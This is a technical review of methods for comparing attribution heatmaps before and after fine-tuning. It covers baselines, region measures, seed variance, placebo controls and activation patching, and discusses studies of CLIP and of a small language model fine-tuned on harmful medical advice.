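If the mug's attribution share is higher after fine-tuning, the training may not be the cause. The two attribution maps may have been computed for different answers, with different baselines or over different sets of images. Repeating the same fine-tuning with another random seed may also produce a different map.

### What to hold fixed

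Both models should get the same images at the same resolution, with the same question wording and prompt template. Developers sometimes fine-tune with a template of their own. Giving each model the template from its own training would then confound the comparison, because a template with half as many tokens will probably receive less attribution whatever the model learned. Running both models with both templates takes twice as many runs but separates the effect of the template from that of fine-tuning.

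The comparison also needs to use the same target score for both models. Suppose the base model answers "white" and the fine-tuned model answers "red". Explaining each model's own answer would compare the evidence for "white" with the evidence for "red", and the resulting maps could differ a great deal even if the two answers had close scores and fine-tuning changed them only slightly. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, explain the model's predicted answer, which suits testing explanation methods on a single model but not comparing two models.

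*Delta-Audit* (Hemmat and Fatemi, 2025) compares two versions of a classifier by subtracting one version's attributions from the other's. It computes both sets of attributions for the class that the updated version predicts, using the same baseline and preprocessing. When the correct answer is known, it is a safer target, because the updated version's prediction may be wrong and the comparison would then describe the evidence for a mistake. In a generative model, the words before the answer also have to match, so both models should score "red" after the same opening, such as "The mug is".

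The comparison also depends on the score used to compute the attributions. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and computes probabilities from the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to all of them changes no probability. Fine-tuning can therefore change the logit for "red", and the attributions computed from it, without changing the model's probabilities. Both the log-probability of "red" and the difference between the logits for "red" and "white" avoid this problem.

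The choice of baseline determines which shifts a comparison can detect. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) uses a baseline with a black image, padding in place of the user's words, and an unchanged template. This isolates the content of the question well. But integrated gradients on the input embeddings would then give every template token an attribution of exactly zero in both models, so they could not detect a shift away from template wording.

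Even a shared baseline can produce a shift. Integrated gradients are complete in each model separately, so the attribution shifts $\Delta_i$ over all parts of the input add up to

$$\sum_i \Delta_i = \big[F_{\text{ft}}(x) - F_{\text{base}}(x)\big] - \big[F_{\text{ft}}(x') - F_{\text{base}}(x')\big]$$

where "ft" stands for the fine-tuned model. The second bracket is the change in the score for the baseline input. In the earlier example, where fine-tuning raised only the black-image probability of "red", by 0.5, the shifts add up to −0.5. Hemmat and Fatemi check whether the shifts add up to the change in the output. With integrated gradients, any gap comes from the baseline, apart from numerical error, so it is worth reporting both models' baseline scores next to the heatmaps.

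The attribution method and its settings should also be the same for both models, since methods often disagree about a single model. Some methods, like Grad-CAM, can also give a different map even when the model's outputs stay the same. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) warns of this problem for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes credit backwards through a network by fixed rules.

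### Which inputs to compare

A model and its fine-tuned version get different questions right, so explaining only each model's correct answers compares them on different images. Still, maps for wrong answers are hard to interpret, which is a reason to exclude them.

Suppose a set of 100 photographs has 50 with a large mug and 50 with a small one. In both models, the mug's share is 0.40 for every large mug and 0.10 for every small one, so fine-tuning has not changed it. The base model answers correctly for all the large mugs and none of the small ones, so its average share over correct answers is 0.40. The fine-tuned model answers correctly for all the large mugs and 30 of the small ones, so its average is (50 × 0.40 + 30 × 0.10) / 80, or about 0.29. It appears to rely less on mugs only because it has learned to answer harder questions. With other numbers, averaging only over correct answers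 could produce a false rise.

Keeping only the questions that both models answer correctly removes this mismatch, but it also removes the 30 questions that only the fine-tuned model answers correctly, where the evidence relied on is most likely to have changed. A better approach is to score the correct answer on all 100 photographs in both models, then report the average shift separately for questions that both models, only one model, or neither model answered correctly.

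The comparison should be paired, which means computing the shift for each photograph and then averaging. Shares vary a lot between photographs because mugs differ in size and position, and most of that variation cancels out in the subtraction. A bootstrap then gives a confidence interval by drawing photographs at random with replacement, recomputing the average shift, repeating this thousands of times and taking the middle 95% of the results. If several questions share a photograph, the bootstrap should draw photographs instead of questions. The CLEVR-XAI dataset of Arras and colleagues, for example, has about 140,000 questions on only 10,000 images, so treating the questions as independent would make the interval too narrow.

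### Why one training run is not enough

Comparing one fine-tuned model with its base on a thousand photographs can show very precisely how the two differ, but not whether the same training would produce that difference again. The random seed sets details of training such as the order of the examples, and two runs that differ only in the seed can end with equal accuracy but different attributions.

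Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned a text classifier 200 times with different seeds and kept models of similar accuracy. They measured stability by correlating each model's word scores with the average of the others. When each class had its own marker name, "John" or "James", the scores agreed almost perfectly. When only one class had a marker, "John", the correlation for the other class fell to about 0.7. The same may happen with visual questions. If someone asks whether there is a mug on the desk and there is none, no region of the image contains the evidence for "no", so such questions probably need more seeds and should be averaged separately.

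Some of this instability may come from LRP, the explanation method Loncour and colleagues used. They kept only texts on which all the models agreed. This prevents differences in the answer from affecting the result, but it leaves out texts on which the models disagreed, where explanations might vary more.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) separates the effect of the seed from the effect of the test set. With 50 models trained on the same data, the importance ranking was unstable for 23% of feature pairs when all models were evaluated on the same test set, and for 37% when the test set also varied. Using the same inputs therefore removes some of the noise but leaves most of it.

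For images, changing only the random seed can change whether an explanation map highlights the object or the background. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, trained small vision transformers on synthetic pictures of an object against background noise. They made maps by applying the model's final classification step to each image patch. With the same data and settings, one seed could give a map that highlighted the object and another a map that highlighted the background, at similar accuracy. They also constructed a toy transformer that gives identical outputs under many different weights, though some weights produce object maps and others background maps. Their maps are not gradient attributions, and they trained the models from scratch. Fine-tuning runs that start from the same base model may differ less, but checking this requires several runs.

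Coarser measures may help. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) ranks image regions by their attribution and correlates the rankings of different models. These correlations were stable across seeds, although individual attribution maps can vary. With five seeds, a simple report would give the average shift for each seed, with its interval over photographs, and the spread of the five averages.

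### Measuring attribution in a region

The measures below turn a pair of heatmaps into numbers. The last column gives the value for an uninformative map, assuming the mug covers 4% of the image.

| Measure | Definition | Uninformative map |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution share | Positive attribution in the region, divided by positive attribution in the whole image | 0.04 |
| Enrichment | Attribution share, divided by the region's share of the image area | 1 |
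| Top-K overlap with the region | Fraction of the K highest-ranked pixels that lie in the region, where K is the region's size in pixels | 0.04 |
| Pointing game | Fraction of images in which the highest-ranked pixel lies in the region | 0.04 if the peak is random |
| Top-region overlap between models | Patches in both models' top 20, divided by patches in either top 20 | About 0.03 with 400 patches |
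| Rank correlation | Agreement between two models' rankings of the same regions, from −1 to 1 | 0 |

The attribution share of an image region has several names. Arras and colleagues call it relevance mass accuracy, and *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) lists it as the energy game, a variant of the pointing game. Its denominator can be the total attribution over the image alone or over the whole input, including the words. A report should state which denominator it uses, because the mug's share of the image total can rise while its share of the whole-input total falls.

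The comparison also needs a rule for handling negative attributions. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* takes absolute values, so evidence against an answer counts as much as evidence for it. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) sets negative values to zero before computing shares. If the mug has attributions of +3 and −2 and the rest of the image has +3, the mug's share is 5/8 under the first rule and 1/2 under the second. Either rule can work, as long as the same one is used for both models.

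A few extreme pixels can dominate a share. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) found that plain gradient maps scored best on this measure for one network for that reason. It therefore uses the top-K overlap, which Arras and colleagues call relevance rank accuracy, and only for objects whose bounding boxes cover less than 33% of the image. Without this restriction, a random ranking would score 0.8 for an object that fills 80% of the image.

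The pointing game is simpler still, but it can reward a bias towards the centre of the image, because photographers tend to put their subject there. In a related test, *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (2025) reports that always choosing the central object was right 37.46% of the time, while its own attribution method reached 49.78% for LLaVA and 67.48% for Gemini-2.0-flash. A fine-tuned model could therefore improve its pointing score just by learning to favour the centre. Testing it on photographs with the mug near an edge would reveal this.

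Another common measure compares the outline of the highlighted area with the outline of the object. Arras and colleagues object that this measure rewards maps that cover the whole object, while a model may need only part of it. For example, a patch of the mug's side is enough to identify its colour.

Top-region overlap and rank correlation compare the two models' maps with each other, so they show how much a map changed but not whether it improved. Suppose the base model ranks four regions in the order laptop, lamp, mug, papers, and the fine-tuned model ranks them mug, laptop, lamp, papers. The rank differences $d$ are 1 for the laptop, 1 for the lamp, 2 for the mug and 0 for the papers. Spearman's rank correlation is

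$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 6}{4 \times 15} = 0.4$$

With hundreds of patches instead of four regions, most of the ranking would concern background patches whose order is largely noise.

An overlap score should also be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Hemmat and Fatemi compare the ten most important features of two classifiers, and one of their three datasets has only 13 features. Any two lists of ten from that dataset have at least seven features in common, so the overlap can't fall below 7/13, or 0.54. Hemmat and Fatemi also use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the features' shares of importance in the two classifiers and is zero when those shares are identical. It can therefore detect changes in the shares even when the top-ten lists stay the same.

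### Enrichment

A large object collects a large share even from a uniform map. Enrichment corrects for this by dividing the share by the area:

$$E = \frac{\text{region's attribution share}}{\text{region's share of the image area}}$$

In an invented example, a mug covers 4% of the image, and fine-tuning raises its share of the image attribution from 0.12 to 0.48. Its enrichment rises from 3 to 12, so after fine-tuning the mug gets 12 times as much attribution as it would from a uniform map.

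*Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) makes a similar correction, dividing the average attribution per pixel outside an object's box by the average inside it. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) does so for attention in a vision-language model, dividing the share of attention in a region by the region's size. The same change can look larger with one correction than with another. In the example, the mug's attribution per pixel is 3.3 times that of the rest of the image before fine-tuning and about 22 times afterwards. This ratio grows almost sevenfold, while enrichment grows fourfold.

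For a single photograph, enrichment adds nothing to the before-and-after comparison, because the area is the same both times and cancels out. It helps when comparing objects of different sizes, but its maximum also depends on size. The maximum is 25 for a mug that covers 4% of the image and 2.5 for a laptop that covers 40%, so an average over many photographs will depend mostly on the small objects. Boxes are another source of error, as *Analyzing Classifiers* notes, because the box around a slim, slanted object contains a good deal of background.

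### Shares and totals

Shares and enrichment don't show how much the image contributes overall. In the same invented example, total image attribution could fall from 2.0 to 0.4 and neither measure would show the drop.

| | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Total image attribution | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Mug's share | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Mug's enrichment | 3 | 12 |
| Mug's absolute contribution | 0.24 | 0.192 |
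| Contribution of the rest of the image | 1.76 | 0.208 |

The mug's share of the attribution quadrupled because the rest of the image lost 88% of its attribution, while the mug's own attribution fell by 20%. A heatmap scaled to its own brightest point would show a clear move towards the mug. But judging by the totals, the image now seems to contribute much less to the answer, perhaps because the model has learned which colours are common.

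Another possibility is that the fine-tuned model stopped responding to irrelevant objects and kept most of its response to the mug, which would be an improvement. Attribution shares alone can't distinguish these two readings, so researchers would also have to look at the attribution to the text and both models' scores for the baseline image, and then change the mug.

Attribution totals are comparable only if both models use the same target score, because attributions to a probability and to a log-probability have different units. Integrated gradients attributions sum to the score difference between the input and the baseline, so the positive total alone can exceed that difference. For example, if the image's positive values add up to 2.0 and its negative values to −1.5, its net contribution to the score is only 0.5. A complete report therefore gives the positive total, the negative total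 and the shares.

### Ten requirements for explaining a change

Even a careful comparison like this only describes a difference. Ciaperoni and colleagues argue in a position paper that an explanation of how a model changed between two versions, called checkpoints, should meet ten requirements.

| Requirement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Aligned measurement | Both checkpoints get the same prompts, targets and settings |
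| Localization | The explanation identifies the layers or components where the change lies |
| Contrastive relevance | It emphasises differences that go with the change in behaviour, and plays down those that appear when behaviour is stable |
| Robustness | It holds for paraphrased prompts and other training seeds |
| Specificity | Placebo controls separate the effect of this training from general drift |
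| Causal verifiability | Researchers can test it by intervening in the model |
| Operability | It gives developers something they can adjust, with little damage elsewhere |
| Onset localization | Intermediate checkpoints show when the change began |
| Traceability | Each claim links to the data, prompts and settings behind it |
| Clarity and calibrated claims | Readers can understand it and can tell correlation from evidence based on intervention |

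Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that measuring behaviour before and after fine-tuning is not enough, because such measurements describe a change without giving its cause and so can't be used to predict the next change or design a targeted repair. In their experiments they repair a change but don't predict one, so the results support the claim about repair better than the claim about prediction.

The experiments use only language models and no images. In the main one, Ciaperoni and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small instruction-tuned model, on harmful medical advice that plays down symptoms. They then searched both models' responses to 93 prompts about emergencies for key phrases recommending urgent care. The original model recommended urgent care for 29.0% of the prompts and the fine-tuned model for 10.8%.

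To explain the drop, they computed integrated gradients for the words of a representative prompt. "Headache" had the highest attribution in the fine-tuned model, but subtracting the base model's attributions showed that "mild" had increased the most. In a made-up example, if "headache" went from 0.40 to 0.45 and "mild" from 0.05 to 0.25, "headache" would still have the highest attribution even though "mild" had the largest increase. An increase for "mild" is consistent with training data that play down symptoms, and "mild" had the largest increase in all three fine-tuning runs, which used different seeds.

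This is still a single prompt. Ciaperoni and colleagues summed attributions over the words of generated responses, but they don't say whether they scored both models on the same response. If they scored each model on its own response, part of the shift may come from differences between the two texts.

A second analysis gives broader support for comparing checkpoints. It broke down the activity of one late layer into features, labelled them by topic, and listed the 20 that changed most. Eight of these had become weaker, and none of the eight was among the fine-tuned model's 20 most active features, so someone who inspected only those most active features would have missed them.

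### Placebo fine-tuning

Any fine-tuning changes a model somewhat, so a difference from the base model may have little to do with the content of the training data. Placebo fine-tuning uses the same settings on data that lack the feature being studied. In the medical experiment, Ciaperoni and colleagues were studying the effect of harmful advice, so they trained the placebo model on correct advice. The placebo model recommended urgent care for 36.6% of the prompts.

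The rise from 29.0% was not statistically significant, but its confidence interval runs from −4.3 to 18.3 points, so the placebo training may well have had an effect. Comparing the two fine-tuned models is more useful. They differ by 25.8 points, with an interval from 14.0 to 37.6, which links the drop to the harmful advice.

In another experiment, Ciaperoni and colleagues added the clause "but it's probably something serious" to the emergency prompts. This made Llama-3.1-8B recommend urgent care significantly more often, but it had almost no effect after the model was fine-tuned on bad medical advice. These results are not good evidence that the medical content caused the change, because a placebo model trained on creative writing also showed no significant response to the clause, and the two fine-tuned models' responses differed by only 3.2 points. The interval for that difference, from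 −12.9 to 7.5, is wide enough to allow for a real difference.

A placebo for the mug questions could use the same photographs and questions but shuffle the answers among the photographs, which keeps the frequency of each answer the same. The model would still learn the format and the common colours. If the mug's share rose as much as it did with the correct answers, learning to read the colour from the mug could not explain the rise. But shuffled answers also reward a model for ignoring the image, which could exaggerate the contrast with real training. A stricter placebo would use correct answers to questions about other objects in the same photographs, such as the lamp. A mug-specific shift should then be larger in the model trained on the mug questions.

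### Activation patching

Attributions can suggest where fine-tuning changed the model, and activation patching tests that suggestion. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the method as overwriting some of a model's internal activations with ones saved from another run and observing how the output changes.

*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses three runs for each image and question. The clean run is normal. The corrupt run adds so much noise to the image tokens that accuracy falls to chance. The patched run is also corrupt, except that one component gets its clean activation back. With $\Delta$ as the logit of the correct answer minus that of an incorrect one, the component's indirect effect is

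$$\text{IE} = \Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupt}}$$

If the clean run gives 4, the corrupt run −1 and the patched run 2, the indirect effect is 3. The total drop was 5, so patching this component alone restores 60% of it.

The saved activations can also come from another model running on the same input. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced this version of patching to compare the language model Llama-7B with its fine-tuned versions on a task that required remembering which object was in which box. Accuracy was 66% in the base model and 82% in two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic. The 72 attention heads that performed the task in the base model still reached 72% to 73% on their own in those two versions, and patching activations from the fine-tuned models into the base model improved its performance. In this case, fine-tuning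 had mostly strengthened an existing mechanism. An attribution shift in a vision-language model might likewise mean that a weak response to the mug became stronger, without the model learning a new way to find it.

Ciaperoni and colleagues patched the base model's activations into the model trained on harmful advice, at layer 22 of 24 and at every generation step. Urgent-care recommendations rose from 10 of 93 prompts (10.8%) to 21 (22.6%), an increase of 11.8 points (confidence interval 2.2 to 20.4). The result was similar for three training seeds.

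The controls make this more convincing. Patching layer 3 brought no recovery, and patching layer 22 of the placebo model did not raise its rate. Putting the fine-tuned model's layer-22 activations into the base model lowered the base model's rate from 29.0% to 10.8%. A direction in layer 22's activations also distinguished the two models' responses, and subtracting it during generation moved the advice towards the safer kind.

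None of this shows that the change is located in layer 22. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, point out that patching one layer has the same effect as replacing all the layers up to that point, because the patch carries everything they computed. The later layers may also be unable to undo what the patch introduces. The contrast with layer 3 suggests that the important changes build up somewhere between layers 4 and 22, which is most of the network. Ciaperoni and colleagues acknowledge that, at the extreme, patching the last layer would reproduce the base model's output.

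*Getting to the Point* (2026) also applies patching to vision-language models fine-tuned to count objects. It swaps one image's internal representation for another's, layer by layer, but both representations come from the same model. For the mug, researchers could combine the two approaches by running both models on the same photograph and moving only the image tokens' activations from one to the other. If fine-tuning left the vision encoder and the merger unchanged, the image tokens entering the language model would be identical, so a patch there should have no effect. Patches at later layers could then show where in the language model the two versions begin to treat the mug differently.

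### Following attribution during training

Ciaperoni and colleagues left the onset of the change open, because they didn't analyse checkpoints from the middle of training. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, tracks attributions from one epoch to the next, an epoch being one pass through the training data. The experiments fine-tune two small text classifiers on two standard tasks for five epochs, with three seeds each. After every epoch, Dhayalkar computes gradient × input for the correct label on the same 500 examples and converts the absolute values to shares, $\tilde{E}_t(x)$. The drift at epoch $t$ is

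$$D_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\Big(1 - \rho\big(\tilde{E}_t(x),\, \tilde{E}_{t-1}(x)\big)\Big)$$

where $\rho$ is the rank correlation. Drift is zero if every word keeps its rank. The reasoning stabilization point is the first epoch at which the average of that epoch's drift and the next one's is no higher than the median drift of the whole run.

This point came at epoch 3 in every run, and accuracy improved only slightly afterwards. Dhayalkar takes this as a sign that the evidence the models rely on stabilizes early. But with five epochs, the definition gives epoch 3 for any drift that falls steadily. The median of the four drift values, $D_2$ to $D_5$, is the average of the middle two, $D_3$ and $D_4$. The average of $D_2$ and $D_3$ is above that median, and the average of $D_3$ and $D_4$ is equal to it. Drift values of 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 therefore give epoch 3, but so do 0.50, 0.49,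 0.48 and 0.47, where drift has barely fallen. The drift curve shows this difference, so it is more informative than the single number.

An explanation may also be stable while the model relies on the wrong evidence. Dhayalkar tested this by adding a label-matching marker to about 80% of the training examples and leaving the validation examples clean. The marker's attribution share peaked near epoch 3. Validation accuracy at that epoch was 1.7 to 4.6 points lower than in the runs without markers, a gap that a developer with no clean run might not notice. The attribution share was a more direct sign of the problem, but only because Dhayalkar knew which word to watch. Dhayalkar also suggests stopping training near the stabilization point to make models more robust, but didn't test this on data that differ from the training set.

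The drift curve starts with the change from epoch 1 to epoch 2, so it leaves out the change from the pretrained model to epoch 1, where much of the drift may happen. A vision-language model can score the answer "red" before any fine-tuning, so its curve could start with the base model. Tracking the mug's share and the total image attribution at each checkpoint would show whether the share rose because the mug gained attribution or because the rest of the image lost it.

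## Does fine-tuning move attribution toward the relevant image regions?

Two groups have compared attributions before and after fine-tuning in CLIP-type models, with opposite results. After fine-tuning on image captions, the attribution for an object's name fell more heavily on the object itself. After fine-tuning on class labels, a smaller fraction of the models' correct answers came with a heatmap centred on the labelled object. Both results may be right, because the groups used different training text and measured different things. The second result is also partly due to its metric, which covers only correct answers.

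### Training on captions

Moeller and colleagues fine-tuned six CLIP models on captioned photographs from COCO and Flickr30k. One was OpenAI's original CLIP, and the other five were later versions trained on other web data, such as LAION. They fine-tuned for five epochs with CLIP's usual objective, which makes each photograph more similar to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. This objective doesn't use boxes or regions, so any shift in attribution towards an object is a by-product of learning to match captions.

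To measure the shift, they took the second-order scores for an object's name in the caption and calculated what share of the positive attribution fell inside the box that annotators had drawn around the object. The test covered about 3,500 image-caption pairs from COCO and 8,000 from Flickr30k, and each object was the only one of its class in the photograph. The median shares, in percent, were:

| Model | COCO, before | COCO, after | Flickr30k, before | Flickr30k, after |
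|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 72.3 | 78.0 | 64.4 | 73.4 |
| LAION | 49.4 | 71.1 | 38.2 | 54.6 |
| CommonPool | 43.0 | 57.7 | 36.7 | 44.6 |
| DataComp | 38.5 | 72.4 | 32.8 | 50.7 |
| DFN | 46.5 | 71.4 | 35.4 | 53.1 |
| MetaCLIP | 44.2 | 57.5 | 37.0 | 49.2 |

The median and the pointing-game score both rose in all twelve comparisons. For the LAION model on COCO, the highest-ranked patch was inside the correct box for 63.3% of objects before fine-tuning and 83.2% afterwards. The proportion of objects with more than 80% of the attribution inside the box rose from 22.0% to 47.3%.

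OpenAI's model gained only 5.7 points on COCO, compared with 13.3 to 33.9 for the others, but it started far higher. Moeller and colleagues take the large gains as a sign that the other models had not generalised well beyond their original web data. The fine-tuning and test photographs came from the same collection, so the gains may not carry over to other kinds of photograph. The researchers could have tested this on a third dataset, which has captions built from templates, but they report results on it only for the unmodified models.

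The significance tests compare results across objects, and each row of the table describes a single fine-tuned model. A different random seed would change the figures, though a lucky seed is unlikely to explain twelve rises out of twelve. The lack of a control is a more serious gap. Fine-tuning on the same photographs with shuffled captions would have shown how much of the rise depends on captions that match their images.

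The results differed widely between kinds of object. In the LAION model before fine-tuning, the mean share inside the box was 0.92 for sheep and 0.07 for snowboards. It was also high for bears and elephants, and low for cell phones and baseball bats. Most classes improved with fine-tuning. Horses, benches, giraffes, airplanes and clocks improved most relative to the spread within each class. In one photograph, the word "surfboard" had a negative attribution on the surfboard before fine-tuning and a clearly positive one afterwards.

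To study the failures, Moeller and colleagues collected about 200 image-caption pairs for each of three models in which less than 20% of the attribution fell inside the object's box. Roughly half showed scenes whose objects usually occur together, such as bathrooms, offices and baseball fields. Other causes were partly hidden objects, unusual scenes, misidentifications, and attribution that spilled slightly over the edge of the box.

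The training objective may be too weak to separate objects that usually occur together. If nearly every photograph of a mug on a desk also contains a laptop, a model can match "mug" to the laptop and still choose the right caption, because few other captions in the batch describe a desk. Fine-tuning on COCO seems to have reduced this confusion a little. The attribution between one object's name and the other named object was negative in 70.1% of cases afterward, up from 65.6%.

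### Training on class labels

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied image classification with four vision-language models: ALBEF, BLIP and two sizes of OpenAI's CLIP. They used two datasets that cover many kinds of object (ImageNet and CalTech-101), one of dog breeds (Stanford-Dogs) and one of bird species (CUB-200-2011). They compared zero-shot classification, in which a model without further training picks the class whose name best matches the image, with linear probing, fine-tuning that keeps CLIP's pretraining objective and uses class names as the text, and standard fine-tuning as a classifier.

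For each image, they computed a heatmap for the correct class, whichever class the model had predicted, using the gradient-weighted attention of Chefer and colleagues. They called the evidence valid if at least half of the heatmap's total fell on the labelled object. Every image then belongs to one of four groups: right with valid evidence (RR), right with invalid evidence (RW), wrong with valid evidence (WR) or wrong with invalid evidence (WW). Their two metrics are

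$$\text{PT} = \frac{RR}{RR + RW}, \qquad \text{IR} = \frac{RR}{RR + WR}$$

Prediction trustworthiness (PT) is the fraction of correct answers that have valid evidence. Inference reliability (IR) is the fraction of images with valid evidence that the model classifies correctly. Averaged over all models and datasets, the results in percent were:

| Setting | Accuracy | Prediction trustworthiness | Inference reliability |
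|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 53.74 | 71.26 | 56.65 |
| Linear probing | 72.50 | 64.78 | 75.67 |
| Fine-tuning with the pretraining objective | 80.99 | 67.95 | 81.71 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 81.63 | 67.01 | 83.52 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes correct predictions less trustworthy but makes models better at using valid evidence once they have found it. The second conclusion is weaker than the rise in inference reliability suggests, because inference reliability is just accuracy on the images with valid evidence and goes up whenever accuracy goes up. Under standard fine-tuning, it is 1.9 points above overall accuracy, compared with 2.9 points in the zero-shot setting. A valid heatmap is therefore a weak indicator of whether the answer is right, and slightly weaker after fine-tuning.

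Under standard fine-tuning, trustworthiness fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. It rose for BLIP on the bird dataset (23.93% to 25.85%) and for the smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/32, on CalTech-101 (73.44% to 80.01%) and the birds (30.57% to 55.43%). The other two kinds of training added five more exceptions. Wang and colleagues attribute the exceptions to ALBEF and BLIP starting with very little knowledge of birds, with accuracies of 12.43% and 16.88%, but this explanation fits only three of the eight. The other five involve CLIP models, including ViT-B/32 on the birds, which had the largest rise under standard fine-tuning even though it already classified 52.33% of them correctly.

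Trustworthiness also fell when they changed the optimizer, the learning rate or the heatmap method, and when they tested on corrupted images. They suggest that training on labels alone rewards shortcuts, since the objective doesn't depend on where the evidence comes from. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing the backgrounds.

Evidence counts as valid when more than half of the heatmap falls on the labelled region, so a drop from 55% to 45% makes it invalid, but a larger drop from 95% to 55% does not. The labelled region was a rectangular box for ImageNet and the dogs, and a close outline for CalTech-101 and the birds. If a box covers more than half of the picture, even a uniform heatmap counts as valid. This may partly explain why zero-shot trustworthiness for the larger CLIP model, ViT-B/16, was 87.05% on ImageNet but 29.38% on the birds.

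### How newly correct answers change the metric

Prediction trustworthiness looks only at correct answers, and fine-tuning changes which answers are correct. The published figures are enough to recover all four groups of images. Multiplying accuracy by trustworthiness gives the percentage that are right with valid evidence, and dividing that by inference reliability gives the percentage with valid evidence overall. For ViT-B/16 on ImageNet in the zero-shot setting, this is

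$$0.6330 \times 0.8705 = 0.551, \qquad 0.551 / 0.6633 = 0.831$$

The percentages below, derived in this way from the tables of Wang and colleagues, compare that setting with standard fine-tuning.

| Derived percentage of all images | Zero-shot | Standard fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Right, valid evidence | 55.1 | 67.4 |
| Right, invalid evidence | 8.2 | 13.8 |
| Wrong, valid evidence | 28.0 | 13.6 |
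| Wrong, invalid evidence | 8.7 | 5.3 |
| Valid evidence, all images | 83.1 | 80.9 |

Right answers with valid evidence became much more common, but right answers with invalid evidence increased by a larger proportion, so trustworthiness fell by 4.1 points, from 87.05% to 82.98%. Across all images, the share with valid evidence fell by only 2.1 points.

The difference arises because the newly correct images were worse from the start. In the zero-shot setting, 87% of the correctly classified images had valid evidence, compared with 76% of the misclassified ones. Suppose fine-tuning had left every heatmap exactly as it was and had only turned some wrong answers into right ones, chosen at random, until accuracy reached 81.19%. Trustworthiness would then be

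$$\frac{55.1 + 17.9 \times 0.762}{81.2} \approx 84.7\%$$

This accounts for about 2.4 of the 4.1 points without any change in the evidence the model relies on. The split is only a rough estimate, because the images the model actually started getting right were surely not a random selection.

On Stanford-Dogs, trustworthiness fell in all four models under standard fine-tuning, but the derived percentage of all images with valid evidence rose in all four, by 0.1 to 2.7 points. This can happen when a model starts to get many of the harder photographs right, as ALBEF did. Before fine-tuning, it got only 29% of the dogs right, and 95% of those had valid evidence, compared with 91% of all images. Afterwards it got 81% right, and trustworthiness fell to 92% even though the heatmaps had improved slightly overall.

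Across all 16 combinations, the derived percentage with valid evidence rose in eight and fell in eight. The average fell 1.8 points, from 67.6% to 65.8%, while average trustworthiness fell 4.3 points. The largest falls were on CalTech-101, where ALBEF went from 76.6% to 49.7% and BLIP from 58.9% to 40.5%. Standard fine-tuning on labels therefore moved attribution strongly away from the object in a few cases, but in most others the change was small or went towards the object.

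The size of the change also depends on the heatmap method. For ViT-B/32 on ImageNet, Wang and colleagues repeated the test with heatmaps made from the gradient of the attention alone. Trustworthiness fell by 9.0 points under standard fine-tuning, compared with 3.1 points using their main heatmap method. The derived percentage of all images with valid heatmaps also fell, from 71.4% to 63.2%, so newly correct answers can explain only a small part of the 9.0-point drop.

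### An earlier comparison with a frozen encoder

*Intriguing Properties of Visual-Language Model Explanations* (Agarwal, 2023) compared zero-shot CLIP with a version trained to recognise car models or professions. The explanation method searched for the smallest region that would lower the correct class's score when blurred. On the deletion test, where a smaller area under the curve is better, zero-shot CLIP's area was 18.52% smaller for cars and 5.44% smaller for professions. Its explanation maps also looked more focused on the objects.

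This result says little about what full fine-tuning does, because Agarwal used linear probing, so the image features were the same in both settings.

The zero-shot and trained explanations also used scores with different scales. The zero-shot score was the cosine similarity between the image and a caption such as "a photo of a chef", while the trained score was a softmax probability. If deletion lowered the similarity from 0.30 to 0.20 and the probability from 0.95 to 0.10, the area under the similarity curve would be smaller almost regardless of which map was better. The difference in scale could also affect the maps themselves, because the search penalised large regions, and the same penalty matters more when the score can fall by only 0.10 than when it can fall by 0.85. Zero-shot maps might therefore be more compact simply because their scores have a smaller range.

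Agarwal avoided the problem of changing correct answers by explaining only images that both versions classified correctly. Another test covered each person's face with a black patch. In images of women, the highest-ranked pixels still lay on the patch 20.45% of the time for the trained version and 12.50% for zero-shot CLIP. In images of men, the figures were 29.41% and 21.17%. Agarwal interprets this as the trained version using the location of the face as a proxy for gender. But the test set had only about 200 images, so each gap is roughly eight photographs, and the caveat about the difference in scores also applies here.

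### Learning rate and task affect the direction

Two studies from 2026 followed the attention inside CLIP's image encoder through many fine-tuning runs. They measured the attention of the CLS token, a special token that collects information from the image patches and provides the final image vector. If $a_j$ is the fraction of this attention on patch $j$, its entropy is

$$H = -\sum_j a_j \log a_j$$

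Entropy is zero when all the attention is on one patch and highest when every patch gets the same amount. A fall in entropy during fine-tuning means attention has become more concentrated.

In *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP*, Xia (2026) fine-tuned the same CLIP model 80 times, using two datasets, two methods (full fine-tuning and LoRA), four learning rates and five seeds. The datasets were EuroSAT, satellite images labelled by land use, and Oxford-IIIT Pets, images of cat and dog breeds. On EuroSAT, full fine-tuning raised entropy by 1.83% at the lowest learning rate and lowered it by 3.99% at the highest, while LoRA raised it at every rate. On Pets, full fine-tuning lowered entropy at every rate, by 1.57% to 3.63%, and LoRA changed it by less than 1%.

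The same model and dataset can therefore produce opposite attention shifts at different learning rates. Most published heatmap comparisons use a single learning rate, so they might have shown the opposite shift at a different one.

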